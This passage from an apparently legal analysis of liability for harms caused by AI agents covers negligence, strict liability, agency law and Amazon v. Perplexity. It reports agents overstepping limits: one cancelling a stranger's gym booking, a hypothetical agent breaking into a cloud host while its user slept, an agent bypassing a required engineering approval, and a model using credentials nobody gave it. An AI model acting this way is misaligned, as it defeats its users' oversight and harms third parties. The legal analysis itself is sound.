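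Courts also consider foreseeability when deciding whether a loss is too remote. IMDA's group said that a defendant generally has to have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Its example was a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss. By the same reasoning, Bird could foresee that an agent competing for scarce places might deprive somebody of one, even if he did not foresee how.

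There had also been public warnings about OpenClaw. In February, Fortune (2026) reported one expert's advice that ordinary users should experiment with it as though handling a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. Anthropic might point to its later judgement that its models, which had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, were unlikely to behave that way in ordinary use. Booking a gym class is ordinary use, although cancelling a reservation is much milder than what happened in those tests. Anthropic's own pre-release report on Opus 4.6 had also described the model using credentials that nobody had given it for the task.

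The claim would probably fail on the last element, proof. Being first on the waiting list gives the stranger only a chance of attending one class. Even if the stranger would certainly have got in, the loss might be no more than the price of the class and some annoyance. The stranger may not know that anyone cancelled the place, and the best independent record of what happened is presumably in the logs of the booking company, which would be giving a claimant evidence against itself if it shared them.

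Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable. He thought existing law might apply to someone who had acted recklessly or a business that had supplied a defective service. Whether anyone also broke computer-access law is a separate question. In practice the stranger bore the loss, as people harmed by agents probably will whenever the harm is too small to justify a lawsuit.

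### Alice told her agent to ask first

In the Melbourne case, a claimant can point to a missing check and to a user who had some warning. A claimant can point to neither in Alice's case, the hypothetical that IMDA's group used to test the law. Alice tells her agent to ask before taking any high-impact step, but it breaks into a cloud host to get the details it needs to book a class.

Alice repeats that instruction with every new task and gives examples of what she means, such as making purchases. The credit card details she has shared come with a payment limit. The host has taken its industry's standard security measures. The vendor's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may do unexpected things, and make users responsible for its actions. The break-in causes the host more downtime and financial loss, and exposes the data that identity thieves later use against its other customers.

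The group drew up a table of what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required. The parties included a tool supplier, which provides the software the agent uses to click and type in a browser. The main entries were as follows.

| Party | What it controls | What reasonable care might require |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, data, safety tests, guardrails | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclose remaining risks |
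| Tool supplier | How the browser tool works and who can use it | Possibly block websites known to be harmful |
| Agent vendor | The agent's design, standing instructions, tools and approval steps | Test whether it follows instructions and acts safely; let users supervise it; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | The goal, the wording, supervision and approvals | Tell the agent to ask first; possibly monitor its work |
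| Cloud host | Little control over the agent | Possibly take measures against agents in particular, such as tests that block automated visitors |
| The host's other customers | Only where they keep their documents | Probably nothing |

Alice met the clearest expectation the table sets for users. The group doubted that she should also have to monitor the agent. A general-purpose agent might do something unexpected at any moment, so she would have to watch it constantly, which would remove much of the reason for using one, particularly for a booking that opens at midnight.

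Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model provider. Some would limit its responsibility to general risks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others thought it should do more because it has the most control over the model. Disclosure can help, because if a vendor knows that a model sometimes acts without asking first, even when asked to, it can add its own check. But Alice learns very little about what to guard against from a warning that agents may be unpredictable. A disclaimer may also limit the duty of care the vendor owes.

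The cloud host could be a defendant as well as a victim. Its customers might claim that it failed to protect their data. If it sued the vendor, the vendor might argue contributory negligence, meaning that the host was partly to blame for its own loss. Both arguments are difficult because the group assumed that the host had standard security measures. The group left open whether hosts should guard against agents specifically, and thought the answer might change as agents became more common. The Melbourne case doesn't raise this difficulty, because the missing check was a basic protection against any user.

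Causation is harder to prove in Alice's case. Before breaking in, the agent wrote an account of its reasoning. It said that the step was high-impact and that it would normally consult Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full. If that account is accurate, Alice could not have prevented the break-in by wording her instruction better, because the agent understood the instruction and disregarded it. But the account, like the PocketOS agent's confession, may not be accurate.

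A claimant might struggle to identify what went wrong even if the vendor cooperates. An expert can be paid to check ordinary code for an error. Behaviour that a model learned from data is harder to trace, because there is no agreed standard for the number or variety of examples it should have learned from. Some members thought this made a fault-based claim nearly impossible. Others replied that courts regularly deal with difficult evidence and can divide responsibility among several parties.

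### Is unpredictability foreseeable?

The distinction between the type and the manner of harm helps Alice's victims less than it helps the gym member. Anyone can foresee that a booking agent might make a bad booking or waste money. It is less obvious that someone who supplies or uses one should foresee identity theft among a cloud host's customers. IMDA's group thought a defendant could argue that the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday tasks.

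A claimant could make the harm look foreseeable by describing it more broadly, as financial loss or misuse of data. The group acknowledged that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs. Foreseeability therefore depends largely on how generally a court describes the harm, which it cannot decide from the facts alone.

To get around this difficulty, some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave in unexpected ways, so companies and users who give them a lot of autonomy have foreseen that risk and accepted it. They also pointed out that autonomy is partly a design choice, such as the decision to let an agent control a web browser. The objection is that expecting an agent to do something unforeseen does not identify any type of harm. If that general expectation were enough, almost any harm would count as foreseeable, and this part of the test would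 hardly limit liability.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A vendor that knows agents have bypassed absent people to finish their tasks can foresee that another agent may do the same, without having to predict which system it will break into. One member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the change. Alice's agent faced much the same obstacle. The Melbourne case and others like it add to what vendors can reasonably be expected to know.

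Even so, foreseeing a risk does not make someone negligent. The claimant must also identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take.

### When everyone has taken care

Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, which do not prevent every accident. If a vendor reduces serious overstepping to one task in a million and its customers run ten million tasks a month, there will still be about ten serious incidents a month. A court could find that the vendor had taken enough care if any further precaution would make the agent nearly useless or cost far more than the harm it prevented. The same may be true of the model provider, the user and the platform, in which case the victims have nobody to claim against in negligence.

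IMDA's group thought this was possible in Alice's case, given the limits of current guardrails. It is less certain that the vendor took enough care. Alice's instruction worked only if the model followed it. The vendor might have built a separate control that blocked high-impact actions until she approved them, regardless of the model's output. Kay made a similar point about Melbourne when he told Information Age that security could not depend solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate.

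This kind of control is easier to build for purchases than for break-ins. Software can recognise a payment and hold it for approval, but an agent can break into a server through a series of requests that each look harmless. If Alice had to approve every request, she would be back to supervising the agent constantly. A vendor could therefore take reasonable care and still fail to stop the break-in. But a court should not assume that the vendor took reasonable care just because what the agent did surprised everyone.

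### Strict liability shared among the suppliers

The group considered strict liability as the alternative. In one version, the model provider, the agent vendor and any business deploying the agent would share liability, and a victim could claim against any of them. The one that paid could then seek contribution from the others according to their responsibility. Because those disputes could be slow, the law might instead name one company to compensate victims first, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the victims.

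Alice's victims could then leave the dispute over fault to the companies, which have far better access to the evidence. Supporters also expected clearer rules to make users more confident and to encourage vendors to limit what their products could do and add better safeguards.

Critics worried that the liability would have no clear limit. Legislatures and courts have usually reserved strict liability for defective products and dangerous activities, whose harms are easier to define in advance. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case, a landowner was liable without fault when water escaped from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group compared this to an agent behaving unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to treat AI agents as dangerous things. An agent can also cause harm across many systems and countries, and companies might stay out of some markets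 if they could not estimate what they would owe.

The objection that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike is weaker when several companies share the liability. A careful vendor could claim a larger contribution from a careless model provider. If nobody had been careless, the vendor would still have to pay something, but somebody has to bear that loss, and the vendor can spread it across its customers through its prices. To keep users careful, the law could let the companies claim contribution from a user who had ignored obvious warnings, without requiring the victim to sue that user.

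The group discussed several compromises. Strict liability could apply only to high-risk uses or to agents supplied to consumers, or the amount a company had to pay could be capped. Liability could also be limited to harm within a certain distance of the agent, such as one or two "hops". A one-hop limit would presumably cover the cloud host, whose servers the agent attacked. It might exclude the host's customers, who had even less chance of preventing the loss and are probably less able to absorb it.

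Shared liability also works better for some agents than others. Alice's vendor is a company with paying customers and could buy insurance. OpenClaw is free, so it has no sales income to compensate a stranger with, and a model provider that paid the whole claim might recover nothing from the project. Exempting free software would avoid that problem, but strangers with the same injury would then have different remedies depending on which agent their neighbour had installed.

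A smaller change would be to presume that a supplier was at fault unless it proved otherwise. This would help victims who cannot obtain the logs and test results, because the company that held them would bear the burden of proof. A supplier that proved it had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing, so the change would not help victims when nobody was at fault.

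## Agency law and software that acts: Air Canada, Workday and Quoine

The gym member and Alice's victims would recover little in negligence unless they could show that somebody had been careless. Agency law can make one person liable for another's act without proof of carelessness. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases its account of the whole subject on the idea that people who choose to act through legal agents should not escape the consequences of that choice. The user of an AI agent has made a similar choice, but the rules assume that a legal agent is a person, which an AI agent is not.

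### A $500 limit and a $5,000 order

American courts often take their rules on agency from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that carries great weight but does not bind them. Suppose first that Mara has a human assistant. She needs acid-free boxes for her archive, so she gives the assistant her login at a supplier's website and a $500 spending limit. The assistant signs an order for $5,000.

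Mara will say that the assistant had no actual authority to do this. Actual authority covers what a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and actions. Nobody could reasonably take a $500 limit as permission to spend $5,000. A vaguer instruction would give the assistant more discretion. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The employer would probably have to accept the bill, because the matter was urgent and the employer set no price limit.

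The supplier can hold Mara to the order even if the assistant had no actual authority, as long as it had apparent authority. The supplier must have reasonably believed that Mara had authorised the order, and that belief must be traceable to something Mara did, not just to the assistant's own assurances.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses two relevant American cases. In one, a company gave a man an email address at its domain. A railway sold him old railcars for more than $115,000, and his cheque bounced. The court refused to make the company pay, because a company email address shows some connection with the company but not authority to buy railcars for it. In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had privately limited the terms on which its agent could hire singers. The agent offered them the usual terms of the trade, and the court held the company to those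 terms because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit.

Mara's $500 limit is private in the same way. Her login is better evidence of authority than an email address because the login is for placing orders. The evidence is stronger still if she has paid for the assistant's earlier orders. But if she normally spends $200, an order for $5,000 might give the supplier a reason to check with her.

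Mara can also approve the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this by telling the supplier that she accepts it, or by keeping and using the boxes once she knows what happened. She cannot ratify only part of the order.

Vicarious liability concerns torts, so suppose the assistant also commits one by cancelling another customer's reservation to free up the boxes. An employer is liable only for torts within the scope of employment, but an act falls outside that scope only if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. The assistant was trying to get boxes for Mara, so Mara would probably be liable to the other customer even though the assistant had disobeyed her about the price.

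A principal can also be liable for their own negligence, but only if the harm was foreseeable. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's list of ways a principal can be negligent: "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". If the assistant had cancelled strangers' reservations before and Mara had done nothing about it, the other customer could rely on this rule.

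Mara also has a claim against the assistant, who had a duty to stay within the authority she gave. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) consider a legal agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and conclude that the agent owes the $50 difference. By that reasoning the assistant would owe Mara $4,500, though a court would probably subtract whatever the extra boxes were worth to her. If the order does not bind Mara, the supplier can usually recover its loss from the assistant instead, because anyone who says they are acting for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

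### Replacing the assistant with software

An AI agent could place the same order, but according to a comment that Kolt quotes from the American Law Institute's Restatement, a program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. The comment adds that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), puts a program in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same view in a textbook, even of a program that serves as a go-between. The reason is that a program cannot hold rights or owe duties.

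If courts keep to this rule, the results for Mara change as follows.

| Doctrine | Human assistant | AI agent treated as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | None above $500 | Does not apply, because the order counts as Mara's own act |
| Apparent authority | Binds Mara if her conduct made the order look authorised | Does not strictly apply; what matters is how the order looked to the supplier |
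| Ratification | Binds Mara if she keeps the boxes knowing the facts | Similar result, because keeping goods can amount to accepting them |
| Vicarious liability | Mara answers for torts within the scope of the work | None, because no employee committed a tort |
| Mara's own negligence | Careless choice or supervision of the assistant | Careless choice, set-up or supervision of the software |
| Claim against whoever exceeded the limit | Against the assistant | None against the software; possibly one against the vendor |

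For contracts, this is harsher on Mara than ordinary agency law, because she can't argue that the buyer lacked authority when the law treats her as the buyer. For torts it is more lenient, because the customer who lost the reservation must prove that Mara herself was careless. The Melbourne gym member would likewise have to prove that Bird was careless. If a human assistant employed by Bird had cancelled the member's place to move Bird up the list, the member might not have needed to prove that Bird did anything wrong.

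DeMott adds that the user of a malfunctioning program cannot avoid liability by comparing it to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for conduct so far outside the job that the employer is not liable for it. The program's failure has the same consequences as the failure of any other tool, even if neither its designer nor its user expected it. This does not make the user liable for every accident the tool causes.

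How long the rule will last is uncertain. Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the drafters cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Some of the scholars Kolt surveys think agency law suits AI agents well, because it already deals with intelligent helpers who depart from their instructions. Others think it would only complicate matters. The comparison with a fax machine now fits poorly, since a fax machine does not choose a supplier. But the rule depends on legal status rather than ability, and even a much better model would have no money to repay Mara.

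### Contracts that no human read

A contract requires agreement, and perhaps neither Mara nor anyone at the supplier looked at the order before it was final. American legislators addressed this problem in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

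DeMott notes that the official commentary to this Act describes an electronic agent as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. Despite the name, it is not a legal agent. But the drafters foresaw software that could learn and act on its own, and suggested that courts might then read the definition to reflect its new abilities.

The Act therefore rules out the argument that there was no contract because no human agreed to it. Whether a particular order binds a particular user is a separate question. The federal law on electronic signatures also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, but only where the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, which leaves the courts to decide what is attributable.

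UETA also lets a person cancel a transaction after a slip, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other side's electronic agent gave them no chance to correct it. The person must act promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. This probably does not help Mara, because she made no slip and it was her software that exceeded the limit. The supplier's website may well also have shown a confirmation page, which the AI agent clicked through.

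She could still argue that she entered the contract by mistake. Courts are reluctant to cancel a contract because one side was mistaken, but they may do so if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. This test is hard to apply when software makes the contract, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it failed to update part of its system properly, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to respond to such shortages by offering to sell Ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 Bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange's software automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying Ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for about 309 Ether. Quoine reversed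 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. The court rejected this argument by four judges to one. The majority looked at what the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such an offer and had meant to exploit the mistake, and found that he had not. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of their trades.

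Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that Quoine was entitled to undo the trades.

The majority's approach depends on software doing only what its programmer specified. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10 Bitcoin, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking. But nobody chose $5,000 for Mara's order. A court looking for "the programmer" would find the model provider, the vendor and Mara, none of whom had this order in mind.

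Mance's question is easier to apply to an AI agent because it does not require a programmer. But it would help Mara only if the order looked absurd. A reasonable supplier would notice if her agent paid $5,000 for boxes worth $500. An order for $5,000 worth of boxes at the normal price would look ordinary, and Mara would be bound on either judge's approach. She might still get money back through the separate rules on unauthorised payments.

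### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for what a company's software does concerned a few hundred dollars. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline did not give the discount after the journey, as a page linked in the chatbot's reply explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

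Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", words that Desai and Riedl quote from the 2024 ruling. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

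Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are responsible for much of what their staff tell customers. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot was a legal agent. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one page of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

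*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is well known but narrow. It was decided by a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The claim also depended on carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The chatbot only gave information. It did not sign or delete anything, and it had none of Moffatt's passwords. Air Canada alone ran the chatbot, wrote the fare policy and took the money, whereas the losses at PocketOS involved four companies.

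The ruling still matters to users, because a business that lets an AI agent deal with its customers is in Air Canada's position. Some businesses accept the loss without a tribunal ordering them to. Desai and Riedl mention a founder who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted to customers.

California has since rejected Air Canada's argument in legislation. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars users, vendors and model providers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

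Defendants can still blame one another. AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A vendor sued over Alice's case could argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in at the cloud host, though not that its agent had decided by itself to break in. In practice, much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same. The statute also creates no new duty, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or establish another ground for liability, and it contains no guidance on how to divide the loss among the defendants.

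### How far the comparison with human agents holds

Several American scholars think comparing software to an assistant is useful even if software is only a tool, but they disagree about what the comparison is useful for.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, which is a problem because many legal rules depend on intent. They propose holding the people and companies behind the program to objective standards. A court could ask whether those people and companies took reasonable care, or presume that they intended the consequences anyone could have foreseen. In a passage that Kolt quotes, Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

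This directly challenges the results in the table above. When Mara replaces her assistant with software, the customer who lost the reservation can no longer rely on vicarious liability, though the loss is the same. Ayres and Balkin give a good reason to close that gap. Their principle is less help in deciding who should pay, since the user, the vendor and the model provider all have some role in what the program does. Mara may have been free to choose between hiring someone and using software, but she had no say in how the vendor built it.

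Kolt uses agency law to diagnose problems with AI agents and explicitly does not apply it to them as law. One problem is that instructions are always incomplete. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which site it may use, what it may sell or how it may treat customers. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, ask if it was unclear and put the principal's interests first. The law encourages this through rewards, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argues that all three may fail with software, because it might not respond to rewards as people do, can work too fast for anyone to monitor and has nothing that punishment could take away.

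Kolt also warns that applying agency law naively could let a company protect itself by controlling its agent less, because a principal's liability for torts often depends on how much control the principal had. Kolt would prefer to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. Those criteria favour claims against vendors and model providers over claims against someone like Mara. But the two criteria can conflict, as when the party best placed to prevent a loss is a volunteer project with no money.

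Desai and Riedl agree that software is not a legal agent. They treat agency law as a list of things that can go wrong and look for engineering that prevents them. They criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties, whom agency law also protects.

They are more optimistic than Kolt because they think online commerce already has many of the necessary controls. They imagine a historian who asks an AI agent for a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it. Her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

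The example is reassuring about a $24 million charge, but many cards would allow one for $5,000. For smaller sums, Desai and Riedl rely on alerts and on chargebacks, in which the card company reverses a payment. They cite a reporter whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. The reporter learned of it from a card notification. These controls also work best for payments. No card company can flag or reverse what an agent does in a database or an inbox, and nobody could reverse the cancellation at the gym.

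The comparison with human agents has a more basic problem. Agency law relies on an agent who can be sued, owes the principal loyalty and can refuse to do something wrong, and none of this is true of software, at least in the legal sense.

The inability to sue a program matters more to the principal than to outsiders. Someone injured by an employee usually wants the employer's money, not the employee's. But Mara could demand $4,500 from a human assistant and cannot demand it from a program, so unless she can claim from the vendor, she has lost a right that principals with human agents have.

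Loyalty raises a similar problem because the AI agent's vendor has interests that may conflict with Mara's. Older legal writing treated programs as more trustworthy than people because a program can't enrich itself at its user's expense. Desai and Riedl describe an agent that buys a record player for $350, although an identical one costs $300, because its vendor earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The user set a maximum of $450 and may never find out. A human agent who did this without permission would have broken the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want companies to train loyalty into their models, which may help, but a duty on the vendor would be easier to enforce.

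Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Desai and Riedl regard this as a strong safeguard. It partly answers the objection. Still, a human assistant who is told to get boxes at any cost knows that breaking into a warehouse could mean prison. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice's agent recognised that it should ask her first but went ahead without asking. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. Desai and Riedl would have the agent explain what it is about to do, and why, before it takes an irreversible step. If Mara's agent had told her it was about to order $5,000 of boxes, she could have stopped it.

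Desai and Riedl have another reason to limit the comparison. The more courts treat software as an agent in its own right, the more companies will try to blame it, as Air Canada did. That worry is justified if the program is the only agent involved, but it has less force if the legal agent is the company that runs the program.

### Workday as its customers' agent

An American court has allowed a claim on that basis. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

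Workday replied that it was not the employer. But the federal laws against discrimination at work define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that this could cover Workday, because its customers had allegedly handed it a traditional part of hiring, deciding which applicants to reject. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply its customers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others.

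Lin also saw that a different answer would leave a gap in liability. If a vendor secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it did not know, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent. Lin also thought it should not matter that software had made the decisions, because distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could undermine the discrimination laws.

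In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

Lin did not find in 2024 that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. She also dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, and his claims of intentional discrimination. Most importantly, she was interpreting the word "agent" in particular statutes, so the decision does not require courts to treat a software vendor as its customer's agent when the customer loses a database or buys too many boxes.

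Even so, the reasoning avoids the difficulty about legal status. Lin treated Workday, not its software, as the agent. Workday is a company that can owe duties and pay damages, and the software was the tool it used to do the work. A stranger with no contract could therefore sue the vendor directly.

### Could the vendor be Mara's legal agent?

Workday was allegedly the agent of the employers who bought its software. By analogy, the vendor of Mara's AI agent might be Mara's agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, reaches a similar conclusion about a fictional literary agency that uses AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The agency is the author's legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. The software cannot be a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must be answerable to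 the principal, in this case the author.

This would be very useful to Mara. The vendor would have a duty to stay within the authority she gave it, so she could claim her loss on the $5,000 order from a company that might be able to pay. It would also owe her loyalty, so it could not secretly take commissions from suppliers. Third parties could benefit too, because legal agents are liable for their own torts. But Mara would again be a principal, so if the supplier reasonably believed that the vendor was allowed to spend $5,000 of her money, she would have to pay first and recover from the vendor later.

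The obstacle is that the American Law Institute's definition of agency requires consent. A literary agency plainly agrees to represent its authors, but a company that rents out software may have agreed only to keep the software running, and it may expressly deny any agency relationship in its contract. Nobody at the company sees Mara's request or decides whether to accept it.

The definition also requires the principal to control the agent, and it is doubtful that Mara has enough control. DeMott describes a case in which a sponsor gave $8,000 to a website but had no right to decide what the site published. The court held that the site's operator was not the sponsor's agent, although the sponsor hoped to gain from the arrangement. Mara has more control than that, since she sets the task and can stop it, but the vendor's instructions can override hers. Desai and Riedl point to rules that OpenAI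 published for its models in February 2025, under which a model follows the platform first, then the developer and then the user. They conclude that an AI agent working under such rules, if it were a legal agent at all, would be the agent of the company that deployed it, not of the user.

That conclusion is sound for a shop's own assistant, which serves the shop. *Agents Aren't Agents* likewise treats a customer who books a flight through an airline's AI agent as a third party dealing with the airline. The conclusion is less convincing for a product that a vendor sells to Mara as her personal buyer. A law firm is still its clients' agent even though it has rules they cannot override. The vendor's power to overrule Mara may be a reason to impose a duty of loyalty on the vendor rather than to deny that any duty exists.

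The position paper also argues that Cursor falls outside agency law when it updates a user's blog, because it acts under the user's name. This distinction seems weak, since human assistants often place orders in their employers' names and are legal agents when they do. Acting under the user's name does change what the other side knows. The supplier of Mara's boxes would think it was dealing with Mara and would have no reason to ask what her software was allowed to spend. Agency law encourages legal agents to reveal whom they represent, but it does not require an AI agent to reveal that it is software. Platforms may still want to know, as Amazon did when it sued the AI company Perplexity.

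A court would find it easiest to treat a vendor as a legal agent if the vendor ran the AI agent on its own servers, charged for completed tasks and advertised that it would act for the customer. A company that supplied a coding tool for a developer to run and supervise could argue more strongly that it was selling an instrument. With free software such as OpenClaw, there may be no company that agreed to do anything for the user. The instrument rule would then apply to Bird and Yue again.

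## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose access it is when an agent logs in

In August 2026, an American appeals court treated an AI agent as its user's tool, much as the American Law Institute does. The AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon wanted to keep Comet out, so the judges had to decide who enters a website when an agent works inside a customer's account. They decided it was the customer. The court did not hold that the customer must also pay for any damage the agent does there.

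### How Comet shops

Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose Mara has logged in to Amazon, where her account stores her card and address, and asks the Assistant to buy archive boxes. The Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the user's browser always communicates with Amazon directly. The clicks therefore reach Amazon from Mara's computer, though Perplexity's servers help decide what to click.

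Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. It also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself. A browser can identify itself to a website with a short text called a user-agent string. A string that revealed the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that browsers and privacy tools leave out this identification every day.

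In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

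In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case was decided. According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

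### Why the appeals court lifted the order

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the appeal. One of them, Judge Eric Tung, suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the judges instead compared the Assistant to a tool. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Judge Milan Smith's opinion called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

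That ruled out the Assistant but not Perplexity, which is a company and can break the Act. To choose between Perplexity and the user, the judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, where the Supreme Court said in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges did not consider this entry. The user had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

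The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access without authorisation.

The ruling does not entirely remove that danger. If users are the ones accessing Amazon, it might argue that using a banned agent makes their access unauthorised. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users. *Van Buren* held that people do not break the Act by opening information they are allowed to see, even for a purpose the owner dislikes. That would probably protect most users, since they, like Mara, are allowed to see their own accounts.

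An agent that got into somebody else's records, as happened at the Melbourne gym, would be harder to defend under American law. But the Act also requires intent. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If an agent does not, and the user meant only to book a class, perhaps nobody has broken the Act.

Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason as its federal claim, but this part of the ruling is less convincing. The California statute also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers sent the browser instructions for what to do on Amazon's site, so they arguably caused some of the input. The judges replied that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

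Amazon had also produced little evidence that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. It complained that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. The judges also found limited evidence of a security risk.

### Earlier cases on borrowed logins

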